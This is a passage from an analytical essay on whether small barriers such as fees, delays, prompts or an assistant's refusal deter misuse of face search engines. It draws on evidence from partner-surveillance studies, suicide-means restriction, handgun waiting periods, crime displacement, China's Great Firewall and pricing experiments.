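Research on abusive partners gives a better idea of how far highly motivated people will go. Working with New York City's office to combat domestic violence, Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, held 11 focus groups with 39 women who had survived partner abuse. They also interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers, who had together helped hundreds of survivors. From the transcripts they identified 27 types of attack.

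Many of these attacks required no technical skill. The typical attacker is what Freed and colleagues call a "UI-bound adversary" (UI means user interface), who gets into the victim's phone or account and uses the same buttons and menus as she does. Twenty-seven participants described abusers who controlled a victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan that let them see whom she called. Twenty described abusers who had bought the victim's phone. Other abusers installed ready-made spying apps or misused ordinary apps for tracking children or friends.

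These are counts of participants who raised a subject, not estimates of how common it is among abusers. The survivors had all sought help in one city, and nearly all had left the man who abused them. They also couldn't describe surveillance they had never discovered, so the study may make abusers' methods look cruder than they are.

Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, studied five online forums where actual or potential abusers discuss how to watch a partner. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) reports that the methods ranged from shared accounts to recording devices and monitoring the home router. It also cites a survey of online shops by Ceccio and colleagues, who found more than 2,000 devices that people could use to spy on a partner, many of them advertised for that purpose.

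None of these studies repeats the New York one. They support its finding that abusers rely on tools other people have made, but they also suggest that some abusers will pay for them, since shops would be unlikely to stock such a range if nobody bought it.

This evidence supports both sides of the argument about barriers. A man can control a woman for years using nothing more technical than her unlocked phone, so a strong motive doesn't guarantee much technical effort. If such men use whatever is easily available, a free assistant on their own phones would be easier for them to reach than PimEyes. Freed and colleagues recommend making apps harder to misuse by hiding or removing features that mainly interest abusers, which uses friction against people with strong motives.

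But an abuser may use simple methods because they work, not because harder ones put him off. If his partner left and changed her passwords, he might well pay $30. The New York study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also concerns men who already knew their victims' names, homes and friends, so face search would have told most of them little.

### Strangers, new partners and people in hiding

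Most stalkers seem to know their victims already. *Brazilian Favela Women* (2021) cites a survey of 205 university students in the Brazilian city of Campinas, about half of whom reported being stalked. In 87.5 percent of cases the victim knew the stalker. Only roughly a dozen cases involved strangers, too few for firm conclusions.

Practical obscurity may be part of the reason so few stalkers are strangers, since a man can't easily stalk a woman he has seen once and has no way of finding again. If face search removed that protection, a survey from before the change would underestimate the danger from strangers.

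New partners fall somewhere in between, because people who meet through a dating app often hold back their surname and workplace at first. The founders of PimEyes also ran a site called Catfished, which suggested uploading pictures from dating profiles and promised to reveal more about "your crush". They told Laufer and Meineck that they had never finished or published it, although the journalists had been able to search for a face there. Some users might have been checking for fraud, but others would have learned things their match had chosen not to tell them yet.

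People in hiding have the most to lose. A woman who leaves a violent partner can change her name, phone number and town, but he still has photographs of her face. A face search that finds a picture on her new employer's website could be enough to lead him to her.

Police in Moscow have used images from the city's cameras to help abusive husbands find wives who had fled there from elsewhere in Russia, a lawyer told AlgorithmWatch. The husband only had to report his wife missing. The head of a Moscow women's shelter knew of several such cases, including one in which police detained a woman after a camera filmed her on the metro.

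Filing a report takes some effort, but these men didn't have to buy a tool or understand how it worked. The cases show that determined abusers will use face recognition when someone else operates it for them, but not that these men would have given up if they'd had to pay. City cameras can also show where a person is now, which makes them more dangerous than a web search in that respect.

### What the free searches suggest about price

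The most direct evidence about price comes from Dvach, where FindClone customers repeatedly offered to run searches for other users because their allowance was about to expire. One explained that he had bought a batch of searches just to use one. The $5 fee hadn't stopped him, and other users could then benefit from his remaining searches for free.

The people whose replies AlgorithmWatch quotes had very different motives. Some posted pictures of teenagers or stills from sex tapes. One wanted to find a woman who had refused to hire him, and another wanted to mock a woman's baldness. One user asked for help finding the father who had left him ten years earlier, and the FindClone customer turned him down.

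Most of the requests look impulsive, and the people who made them had apparently not bought a subscription. That fits the claim that even a small fee deters opportunists. Posting a picture and hoping for an answer also takes some effort, so the money, or the record that a payment leaves, may have been a bigger obstacle to them than friction. But they may have asked only because free help was on offer. Some might have paid if nobody had replied, though the posts don't show how many.

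Even less is known about determined abusers. The trade in spying devices suggests that some of them will pay to watch a partner, but it doesn't show how many would be put off by a $30 price, or would pay that much for a search that might find nothing. PimEyes is best placed to learn more, since it can see how many people look at a free preview and leave without paying. But to find out whom they were looking for, it would have to keep and examine the faces they uploaded, which would create a new privacy problem.

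## Evidence from suicide, guns and crime on small barriers

Governments record suicides, shootings and burglaries, and have sometimes changed how easy they are to carry out, so researchers have much better data on them than on the misuse of face search. These acts are much more serious than looking up a stranger. If a modest obstacle prevents some of them, people with serious intentions don't always find another way. It is hard to tell prevention from displacement, since a burglary that doesn't happen on one street may happen on the next.

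### The change in Britain's gas supply

Annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were still increasing in most other European countries. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, attribute the fall to the public gas supply gradually becoming non-toxic. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

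Gas suicides made up 40 percent of the 5,714 deaths, or about 2,290, and the annual total fell by 2,021. If nothing else had changed, roughly 270 deaths a year, or 12 percent of the gas suicides, would have been displaced to other methods.

Other things probably changed besides the gas. In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic, but that suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups markedly. In certain groups the rise seemed to offset the fall. That could mean that people switched methods, or that suicide was becoming more common for other reasons and the safer gas hid the increase.

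Scotland and the Netherlands also switched to less toxic gas, apparently with less effect on suicide. Clarke and Mayhew's *Crime as Opportunity* concludes that a simultaneous rise in other kinds of suicide there masked the benefit. This may be right, but displacement to other methods would also produce such a rise. Among men in England and Wales, the suicide rate fell from 145 per million in 1963 to 91 in 1975, then climbed to 120 by 1990. Still, the national total fell by 35 percent, whereas complete displacement would have left it unchanged.

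The gas case is the closest one here to the worry about a free assistant. Gas was already in people's homes, so it had no cost, almost no friction and enormous reach. Other methods remained available after the switch to safer gas, but many people apparently didn't turn to them. Clarke and Mayhew infer that even deeply motivated acts depend on opportunity. The comparison is limited because safer gas closed one route completely, whereas a fee leaves the route open to anyone who pays.

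People do sometimes switch methods. In 1993, a rule adopted for other reasons made another method less deadly in England and Wales. According to *Changes in rates of suicide*, deaths by that method fell in all age groups, and so did the overall suicide rate. Among young people, however, the overall rate didn't change because suicides by a different method increased.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

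In September 1998 the British government limited how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, shops and pharmacies could sell in a single pack without a prescription. This was a much smaller obstacle than the change in the gas supply, because people could still buy the drug in shops.

Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *Studies to evaluate the impact of the 1998 UK legislation*, compared deaths in England and Wales after the law with the number expected from the 1993 to 1998 trend. They found 17 fewer suicides a quarter, including deaths where the coroner couldn't establish intent. This amounts to 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years, a reduction of 43 percent. Assuming that deaths would have stayed level without the law, instead of rising, they estimated a reduction of 36 percent.

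Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had already questioned whether the law caused the fall in paracetamol deaths. Using data up to 2004, they found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen similarly. The aspirin comparison proves little, since the same law restricted aspirin packs. But the law didn't cover antidepressants, which require a prescription, so the fall in deaths involving them suggests that fatal poisonings were declining anyway.

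In a commentary published alongside that study, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) remarked that readers might find the study's conclusion puzzling, because deaths had averaged 212 a year before the law and 154 after it. But comparing deaths before and after can't answer the objection, which is about what would have happened without the law.

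Gunnell and colleagues later gave a better answer. Suicides from other drugs fell by 25 percent after 1998, but without the sudden drop that paracetamol deaths showed, and adjusting for this decline hardly changed their estimate. But the sudden drop disappears if the analysis starts in January 1998, when the new packaging began to reach the shops. There was also no such benefit in Scotland, which had the same law, according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*. The law probably saved lives in England and Wales, but the 43 percent estimate looks high. Gunnell and colleagues also couldn't measure how many people had switched to another method.

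In their hospital data from Oxford, the number of people treated each year for non-fatal overdoses involving paracetamol averaged 567 before the law and 602 afterwards. The law seems to have made overdoses less deadly without reducing how many people took them, because many people act on impulse and use whatever is already in the house.

For face search, this would mean limiting what each search reveals. PimEyes already does something similar with its free previews, which show matching faces without links. But limiting the harm from each act is less effective when someone keeps repeating it. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs as a protection against impulsive overdoses but describes them as unlikely to affect how often people overdose again. Similarly, a stalker who gets a little information from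 each search can keep searching.

### Physical barriers at known sites

Local authorities have put up physical barriers at a number of places known for suicides. Opponents often argue that people will go somewhere else instead. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combines 16 before-and-after studies from high-income countries to test this.

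Deaths at the protected sites fell by 91 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 79 to 96 percent. At nearby sites of the same type, deaths changed by only 1 percent, though only six studies had data on these. Sites of a different or unspecified type had 19 percent more deaths after the barriers went up, but the interval runs from a 10 percent fall to a 58 percent rise, so the increase may be due to chance.

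The uncertain 19 percent rise matters because the other sites had more deaths to begin with. The studies recorded about 12 deaths a year at each of them, compared with about five at each protected site before the work and one afterwards. If the rise were real and due to displacement, it would offset more than half of the lives saved. That is unlikely, because deaths by the same method fell by 23 percent overall and deaths by other methods hardly changed. Too and colleagues add that most of the studies didn't allow for population growth, which makes displacement look larger than it is.

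They found no clear change in suicides as a whole. That isn't surprising, since such places account for only about 1 percent of suicides in Australia, the only country that has measured this. Without a measured fall in total suicides, the case for a net benefit rests on the absence of visible displacement.

An earlier meta-analysis by members of the same group did find more deaths at other sites, but that result came largely from an older study in Toronto. When the Toronto researchers later analyzed more years of data, the increase was gone. An increase that looks like displacement in the first few years can therefore turn out to have another cause.

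Too and colleagues suggest that people at risk may not have known about the alternatives, or that the protected site had a special meaning for them. In Australia, more than 70 percent of those who died at such sites lived over five kilometres away, so they hadn't chosen the site just because it was close. If people didn't know about the alternatives, an obstacle at the best-known site works partly because the other places are less well known. A famous assistant's refusal to name faces could work in the same way, even though less famous engines will name them.

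### Waiting for a handgun

A waiting period makes a gun buyer wait, typically two to seven days, before taking the gun home. It doesn't raise the price or restrict who can own a gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, describe three ways the delay could save lives. Anger or despair may pass, the opportunity to use the gun may be gone by the time it arrives, and people with a short-lived bad motive may never start the purchase.

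They collected every change in American state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014 and estimated

$$r_{st} = \alpha_s + \lambda_t + \beta W_{st} + \gamma B_{st} + \delta' X_{st} + \epsilon_{st}$$

where $r_{st}$ is the logarithm of the death rate in state $s$ and year $t$. The term $\alpha_s$ absorbs whatever is permanently different about a state, and $\lambda_t$ whatever happened everywhere in a given year. $W_{st}$ records whether the state had a waiting period and $B_{st}$ whether it required background checks, while $X_{st}$ covers such things as poverty, alcohol consumption and age. What remains in $\beta$ is the change in deaths when a state adopts or drops a waiting period, relative to states that did neither.

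Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods for gun purchases were associated with 17 percent fewer gun homicides and 7 to 11 percent fewer gun suicides. But states choose their own laws and may tighten them when violence is already about to fall, so the researchers also used a natural experiment. In 1994 the federal Brady Act imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that hadn't chosen one, and an instant computer check replaced it in 1998. Gun homicides again fell by 17 percent, and gun suicides fell by 6 percent. Homicides by other means didn't rise significantly. The evidence on suicide was less clear. Some versions of the analysis suggested that some people switched to other methods, and the fall in gun suicides didn't hold when the analysis allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state.

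Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Medical Xpress (2018) reports on a study in *The Economic Journal* that found the opposite: a clear effect on suicide and none on homicide. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated effects from the fifth year after a law and found almost no clear ones. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 paper by Arnold and Priestley. A working paper by Hadah reports the largest effect on suicide.

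| Study | Gun suicides | Homicides | Sign of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1970–2014 | Down 7–11% | Gun homicides down 17% | Partial for suicide in some versions |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act years | Down 6% | Gun homicides down 17% | Partial for suicide in some versions |
| *Economic Journal* study, in Medical Xpress | Substantially down | No effect | None for suicide |
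| *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* | Down 2%, uncertain | Gun homicides down 1%, uncertain | Outcome not among the main ones |
| Arnold and Priestley, in ICPSR | Down 5% | Outside the main finding | All suicides down 2% |
| Hadah | Down 12% | Outside the main finding | None found |

The effect on homicide is the least certain. The 2024 study's 95 percent interval runs from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, which excludes the 17 percent fall that Luca and colleagues found. Most of the studies agree that gun suicides fall, though by an uncertain amount. Arnold and Priestley's figures suggest that most of the prevented gun suicides don't become suicides by another method. Guns account for roughly half of American suicides, so a 5 percent fall in gun suicides would reduce total suicides by about 2.5 percent if nobody switched methods. Arnold and Priestley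 found a 2 percent fall in the total.

RAND (2026), an American research institute that has reviewed gun policy for a decade, says many areas still lack rigorous research. In an earlier edition of its review, RAND found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, according to Arnold Ventures' *Amid shifting legal and political landscapes*.

It is less clear that passing impulses explain the effect. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) found that the effect came largely from people aged 21 to 34, who had 6.1 percent fewer gun suicides, and that it weakened with age. The paper attributes this to young people's impulsiveness. But Hadah found a 40 percent drop among people over 55, much steeper than for adults as a whole. The two findings can't both be reliable evidence of who benefits. Hadah's subgroup figures are also hard to reconcile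 with each other, because white people account for most American gun suicides and he reports a 37 percent fall among them but only 12 percent overall.

The most useful result for face search comes from Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. This suggests that a delay protects people less when it is easy to avoid. Distance doesn't stop a user from switching to another search engine online, so the main barrier is not knowing that one exists.

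### Locks, burglars and the next street

Criminologists use the term "situational crime prevention" for measures, such as better locks, that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the people who commit it. Clarke and Mayhew thought the gas story strengthened the case for this approach.

Steering locks have both reduced car theft and shifted it to other cars. West Germany made them compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft fell and stayed lower. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971. New cars were then stolen less often, but thieves turned to older cars without the locks.

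A 2009 review of 102 evaluations examined 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved elsewhere after a situational measure. It found this displacement in 26 percent of them. In 27 percent, crime also fell among nearby unprotected targets, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to calculate the size of the shift. In these, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime at the protected targets.

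Diffusion may occur because offenders don't know exactly where the new measures stop, so they overestimate their chance of getting caught nearby. Or they may decide that finding another target isn't worth the trouble. In interviews published in 1984, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look elsewhere after a failed attempt. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

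An assistant's refusal could conceivably have a similar effect if users concluded that face search was illegal or impossible. Nobody seems to have tested this, and users might equally learn from the refusal that face search exists.

These reviews mostly measured whether crime moved to neighbouring streets. Only 5 percent of the studies in the 2009 review checked whether offenders had switched to another time of day, and few followed crime over long distances. For face search, the relevant displacement is a switch to another tool, which criminologists know much less about.

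### Which conditions a face search meets

Taken together, these studies suggest that a small barrier prevents harm when at least some of the following are true:

1. The urge fades before the person gets past the obstacle.
2. The opportunity disappears during the delay.
3. No alternative is equally good, easy to reach and well known.
4. Getting around the obstacle increases the risk of being caught.

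An urge to identify a stranger probably does fade quickly. But paying for PimEyes takes minutes and the results arrive in seconds, which leaves hardly any time to cool off. A fee and a wait therefore stop different people. Earlier, the value of a result to the searcher was a fixed number, $v$. Suppose instead that it starts at $v_0$ and halves every $h$ days. After a wait of $d$ days, he will pay the cost $c$ only if

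$$v_0 \cdot 2^{-d/h} > c$$

The gun studies don't tell us much about a subscription. They would be better evidence for a face search engine that held back its results for a few days. A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows why. A man who is furious after an argument with a stranger would pay $300 tonight to learn her name, but that amount halves each day as his anger fades. A $30 fee won't stop him tonight. If he had to wait four days before he could buy the result, it would be worth less than $19 to him and he wouldn't bother. A mildly curious man who values the name at $5 is stopped by the fee without any wait. A violent former partner whose determination doesn't fade will get past both the fee and the wait.

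Many people with good reasons to search could accept such a delay. Someone looking for her own photos can usually wait a few days, and so can someone checking on a suitor, unless a fraudster is pressing her to send money immediately. But a wait that applied only to new customers would not delay existing subscribers, just as a waiting period for gun purchases does little about people who already own a gun.

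Once the searcher has a photograph, a delay doesn't remove the opportunity to search. The stranger gets off the train, but her picture stays on his phone and will work as well next month as it does today. Seeing it again may even revive his interest. He has to take the picture while she is there, but a fee for searching doesn't make that any harder.

Whether a searcher has an equal alternative depends on what he knows. If he has heard of several face search engines, losing one is a minor inconvenience, because another will do much the same job. He is like a British car thief in 1971, when plenty of unlocked cars were still on the road. Someone who has never heard of any of them is more like the people who apparently didn't know of an alternative to the protected sites, although looking for a search engine online takes much less effort than finding another physical site. This part of the evidence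 therefore supports limited reach as a protection more than it supports the fee.

A man who misuses face search has a low risk of getting caught whichever engine he uses. Unlike a burglar who moves to another street, he doesn't risk meeting an unfamiliar neighbour or dog when he switches engines. A payment record adds some risk, but it deters him only if he thinks about it.

Suicide and shootings also differ from face searches in what the person stands to lose. Someone in a suicidal crisis, or about to shoot a relative, often has powerful reasons not to do it, and an obstacle gives them time to reconsider. A man who is curious about a stranger may feel no such conflict. If he wants the answer only slightly, a small obstacle is enough to stop him, but he also has little reason to hold back once it is gone. The fact that small obstacles sometimes save lives therefore does not show that they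 work even better against idle searches.

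## Evidence from the internet on effort, price and awareness

For years the Chinese government has kept most of its citizens off large parts of the web with a barrier that anyone with a little time and money could get past. Small barriers can still work online, then, though one might expect them to matter less there than they do for burglars and gun buyers, because someone who loses access to one website can usually find another in a minute without leaving the house.

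### A tax on information

The Great Firewall blocks connections from mainland China to foreign sites such as Google, Facebook and Twitter. People get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes their connection through a computer abroad. The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2018), in *Censored*, argues that censorship can be very effective even when it is easy to evade. In earlier testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, she called this method "friction" and compared it to a tax on information that takes readers' time or money. Friction therefore includes both the price of a VPN and the effort of using one. According to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, most people stay behind the firewall because a VPN seems too much trouble for what it offers, and not necessarily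 because they fear the consequences.

Twitter use in 2014 gives a rough idea of how much China's firewall reduced the use of a blocked site. Researchers counted tweets that users had tagged with a location, and estimated that about 160,000 people a day tweeted from mainland China, or 0.026 percent of its internet users. In Hong Kong, which lay outside the firewall, the share was 1.7 percent, about 65 times as high. At Hong Kong's rate, more than ten million mainlanders would have tweeted each day. Roberts's estimate in the South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China* is similar, at 1 to 2 percent of the market share Twitter would have had in China without the block.

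Some of the gap would probably remain without the firewall, because Hong Kong is a more international city and mainlanders had spent years on domestic networks such as Weibo, where their friends were. But only 39 percent of the mainland's Twitter users had set their accounts to Chinese. Many of the others were probably foreigners or people who had lived abroad, so the count overstates the share of ordinary Chinese people on Twitter.

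Roberts found that VPN users were overwhelmingly 35 or younger. They tended to have a degree, speak fluent English, have spent time abroad and take an interest in international politics. The firewall thus let through people with the skill and interest to get past it, whatever they meant to do with that access. If face search works the same way, today's users are a poor guide to what everyone else would do with it.

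These figures are old, and China has since made VPNs harder to get. GPPi's *China's VPN Crackdown* (2026) says outsiders now find it harder to estimate how many people use them. The earlier period is still more useful for a comparison with face search, because the barrier to using a VPN was low then.

### The block of Instagram

On 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram without warning. Mainlanders had used it freely until then, so the block was a natural experiment in how people respond when something they use every day becomes harder to access.

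Researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with places in mainland China that September and October. Their sample contained an average of 6,368 users a day before China blocked Instagram and 3,376 afterwards, so 53 percent carried on, all of whom must have been getting round the firewall. In a single day, one VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reports that members of one forum were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials a minute.

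If the Hong Kong comparison is right, the firewall kept out more than 98 percent of Twitter's potential users, but it stopped only 47 percent of Instagram's users. The block was no easier to get around for Instagram's users, but they were already in the habit of using the service. Those who continued had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up. An article from the Open Technology Fund points out that these people could have used a VPN earlier but downloaded one only when they lost Instagram.

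This suggests that a barrier's effect depends on when it is introduced. Hardly anyone habitually identifies strangers from photographs, so most people are like the mainlanders who had never used Twitter, and a modest obstacle may hold most of them back. If a popular assistant named faces for a year and then stopped, many of its users would already have the habit, as Instagram's users did, so withdrawing the feature would protect the people in photographs less than never offering it.

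Strong, short-lived motives also lead people to bypass the firewall. VPN downloads rose after a chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, when people were desperate for news. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect during the pandemic. Likewise, an opportunist who would normally never pay for face search might go to a lot of trouble to use it just after a furious argument.

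People who got a VPN to keep using Instagram after the block could also reach every other blocked site. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts created in mainland China jumped by more than 600 percent. Of the newcomers, 80 percent had set their accounts to Chinese, and most of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. They had got past the firewall for the sake of photos, and could then read political news with no extra effort or expense. Similarly, people who install a mass-market assistant to help with homework or recipes would also get any face search it contained, without having decided that they wanted one.

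### Forwarding limits and prompts

Obstacles much smaller than a VPN can also change behaviour. Since April 2020, WhatsApp has let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it has already been forwarded many times. They can still send it to twenty chats one after another, or copy the text. Within weeks, the company reported that the spread of such messages had fallen by 70 percent. This figure is the company's own, has no comparison group, and excludes messages that people copied by hand. But such a large fall suggests that many people forward things only because it takes a single tap.

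The psychologist Lisa Fazio tested a different kind of friction in *Pausing to Consider Why a Headline Is True or False Can Help Reduce the Sharing of False News* (2020). About 500 Americans said how likely they would be to share various headlines. Some first had to explain how they knew each headline was true or false. The pause made them less willing to share false headlines but not true ones. A fee on sharing would have discouraged sharing both kinds. The experiment did not measure actual sharing.

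Twitter ran a large field test of a similar idea, described in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022). When software flagged a draft post as offensive, randomly chosen users saw a prompt asking them to reconsider. They deleted 9 percent of these drafts, revised 22 percent and posted the other 69 percent unchanged. Overall, users assigned to see prompts posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than users who were not.

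A message that users can dismiss with one tap therefore has a small effect, even on impulsive behaviour such as angry replies. The tick-box on PimEyes is about as easy to dismiss. Asking "Would this person want you to find them?" might have a larger effect, as Fazio's question did, because it draws attention to the harm. It would do little to deter a determined abuser, who already knows the answer.

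### From one cent to nothing

Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007), in *Zero as a Special Price*, offered people on a university campus one chocolate each, either a Lindt truffle for 15 cents or a Hershey's Kiss, a plainer sweet, for 1 cent. Of those who took a chocolate, 73 percent chose the truffle. The researchers then cut both prices by a cent, so that the truffle cost 14 cents and the Kiss was free. This time 69 percent chose the Kiss.

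A simple comparison of value and price can't explain such a reversal. Let $v_T$ be what the truffle is worth to somebody in cents and $v_K$ what the Kiss is worth. At the original prices, the person prefers the truffle if

$$v_T - 15 > v_K - 1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad v_T - v_K > 14$$

At the lower prices the condition is $v_T - 14 > v_K - 0$, which is equivalent to the earlier one, so nobody who preferred the truffle before should now prefer the Kiss. The result makes sense if being free gives the Kiss extra appeal, $\alpha$. Choosing the truffle then requires $v_T - v_K > 14 + \alpha$, and people who had only slightly preferred it switch to the Kiss.

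For face search, this would mean that cutting the price from one cent to nothing would attract people whom the cut from $30 to one cent did not. The last cent probably matters even more online than at a chocolate stall, because paying a website requires card details and leaves a record, while handing over a coin takes a moment and leaves none.

Later experiments have given less consistent results. Zhang, Lane and Grisolia note that earlier studies disagree even about the direction of the effect, with some finding that people want less of something when it is free. Their own field experiment compared goods priced at one cent with free goods. More people took something when it was free, but each took less, and total demand fell, though not all of the differences were statistically significant. The likely reason is manners, since people asked to judge the two situations thought it less acceptable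 to take a lot of something free than to buy a lot of it for a cent apiece.

The number of people who take something is the more important result for face search, because a single search can identify somebody. Manners may also do little to restrain a person alone with a phone, who isn't depriving anyone else of a search. But nobody has repeated these experiments with a service that most people think they shouldn't use on strangers, and that disapproval might outweigh the appeal of a free search.

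Making a product free can also reduce demand for it. Kellogg Insight's *How Offering a Product for Free Can Backfire* describes experiments in which products that took a lot of time or effort, or seemed risky, were more popular at a very low price than for free. The free offer made people look harder at the time, effort or risk involved. A free search on an obscure website might arouse the same suspicion, since users might wonder what the site would do with the picture. They would have less reason to hesitate over a free search inside an assistant they already used every day. If so, making face search free would raise demand most where friction was already low.

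The experiments tested the effect of cutting the price of sweets and other cheap goods from one cent to zero. They did not measure how many people a $30 fee deters.

### Free access for students in Beijing

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) is the best test of what happens when price and effort fall together. Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and gave some of them 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall. They excluded the 331 students who already used such a tool. Existing tools were free or cost up to $25 a month, and most of the students had heard of them or knew someone who used one. Neither price nor lack of awareness can therefore fully explain why four in five students didn't use one, although the free tools tended to be slower and less reliable.

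Chen and Yang chose one of the best tools available. It normally cost $25 a month, took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically. Only 53 percent of the students who received it free without further encouragement activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. For comparison, Chen and Yang used the same emails and chat messages to give 100 randomly chosen students a free subscription to a Chinese video service, and 86 percent activated it within a week. The students were clearly reading their messages and willing to accept a free service, but many of them didn't want the tool.

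Those who did use the tool showed little interest in foreign news. Fewer than 5 percent of active users visited foreign news sites more than twice a week on average. To find out why, Chen and Yang encouraged some of the students in two stages:

- For two months, newsletters told them about foreign sites that they might not know, including the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and explained that these covered sensitive events differently. The students' reading hardly changed.
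- For the next two months, quizzes paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find only by visiting the *Times* site. Their reading rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

In the 14 months after the payments ended, these students still spent 4.4 minutes a week more on the site than those who had received only the tool. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), they read it for nine minutes on average around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, compared with about two minutes for the others. David Yang concluded that people who want to weaken censorship have to think about demand as well as supply.

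The experiment also shows that willingness to pay can change. When the free period ended, Chen and Yang offered the tool for $4.50 a month, and about 23 percent of the newly exposed students bought it. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that 52 percent showed a continued interest in paying for such tools. In terms of the earlier model of misuse, using the tool raised its value, $v$. A fee that deters someone who has never used a tool may therefore not deter them after a free trial.

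So experience mattered more than price or awareness. This complicates the idea that limited reach is a barrier. The newsletters told students about foreign news sites and the tool let them open those sites with a click, yet most students still didn't visit them. If naming strangers is like reading foreign news, a free assistant could offer it to hundreds of millions of people and few of them would use it.

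But removing the barriers was enough to change what students did when they already wanted something. Active users who had received no encouragement spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including about 9 on YouTube and 8 on Facebook. About 77 percent of male participants and 62 percent of female participants used the tool to visit pornography sites at least once. These percentages must refer to students who had activated the tool, since too few did so for the figures to describe all participants. The researchers had told students that the server logged their browsing, but this apparently didn't deter them.

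Curiosity about a stranger seems more like interest in pornography or Facebook than interest in a newspaper's report on China's polluted groundwater, the subject of one of the quizzes. People don't need a newsletter to make them wonder who an attractive person on a train is. The people who asked for searches on Dvach and 4chan wanted them without any encouragement, but they were users of notorious forums and may not resemble the public.

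People who got a VPN for photos after the Instagram block also encountered politics, which appears to conflict with the Beijing experiment. On their first day on Twitter, these newcomers wrote less about politics in Hong Kong than established users did, but by the second day they had begun to resemble them. The evidence is preliminary, but a plausible explanation is that Twitter showed them political posts while they were following pop stars, whereas the Beijing students had to decide to visit a newspaper. A feature that an assistant suggests when a user uploads a photo would probably spread more like the politics on Twitter, while one that users had to look for might be used as little as the *Times* was in Beijing.

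Chen and Yang (2019) calculate in *The Impact of Media Censorship* that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people got free access, partly because information spread only modestly between students. When one student read about a sensitive event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question on it correctly. Useful tricks may spread faster than news, as the VPN tutorials did in 2014.

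### When users go elsewhere

US laws on pornography sites provide some of the clearest evidence of displacement online. Many states now require these sites to check visitors' ages, often with an identity document. Some of the largest sites complied or blocked visitors from those states, while others ignored the laws. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in these states with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states that matched their search trends before the law.

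Searches for the leading site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for a leading site that did not comply rose by 48 percent and searches for VPNs rose by 24 percent. These percentages can't be added together because each has a different base, and they measure searches, not visits. Still, many users evidently found another route. The alternatives were free, familiar and about as good, and the users had a well-established habit. Being asked for an identity document may also have bothered them more than a fee of a few dollars, as it would anyone who would rather not leave a record.

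Police action against "booters" had more effect, though not for long. A booter is a website that, for a few dollars, floods a victim's internet connection with traffic. Many of the customers are young gamers who want to knock a rival offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared the number of attacks before and after several police operations. After the FBI took down 15 booters in December 2018, attacks fell for about ten weeks. Prison sentences for individual operators had little lasting effect.

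The most interesting measure was a cheap advertising campaign. For about six months, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young men who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while those on American targets continued to rise. The comparison covers only two countries, so something else may have caused the difference. But the advertisements reached people while they were looking for a tool, before they became customers. An assistant that refuses to identify a face can explain why at a similar point.

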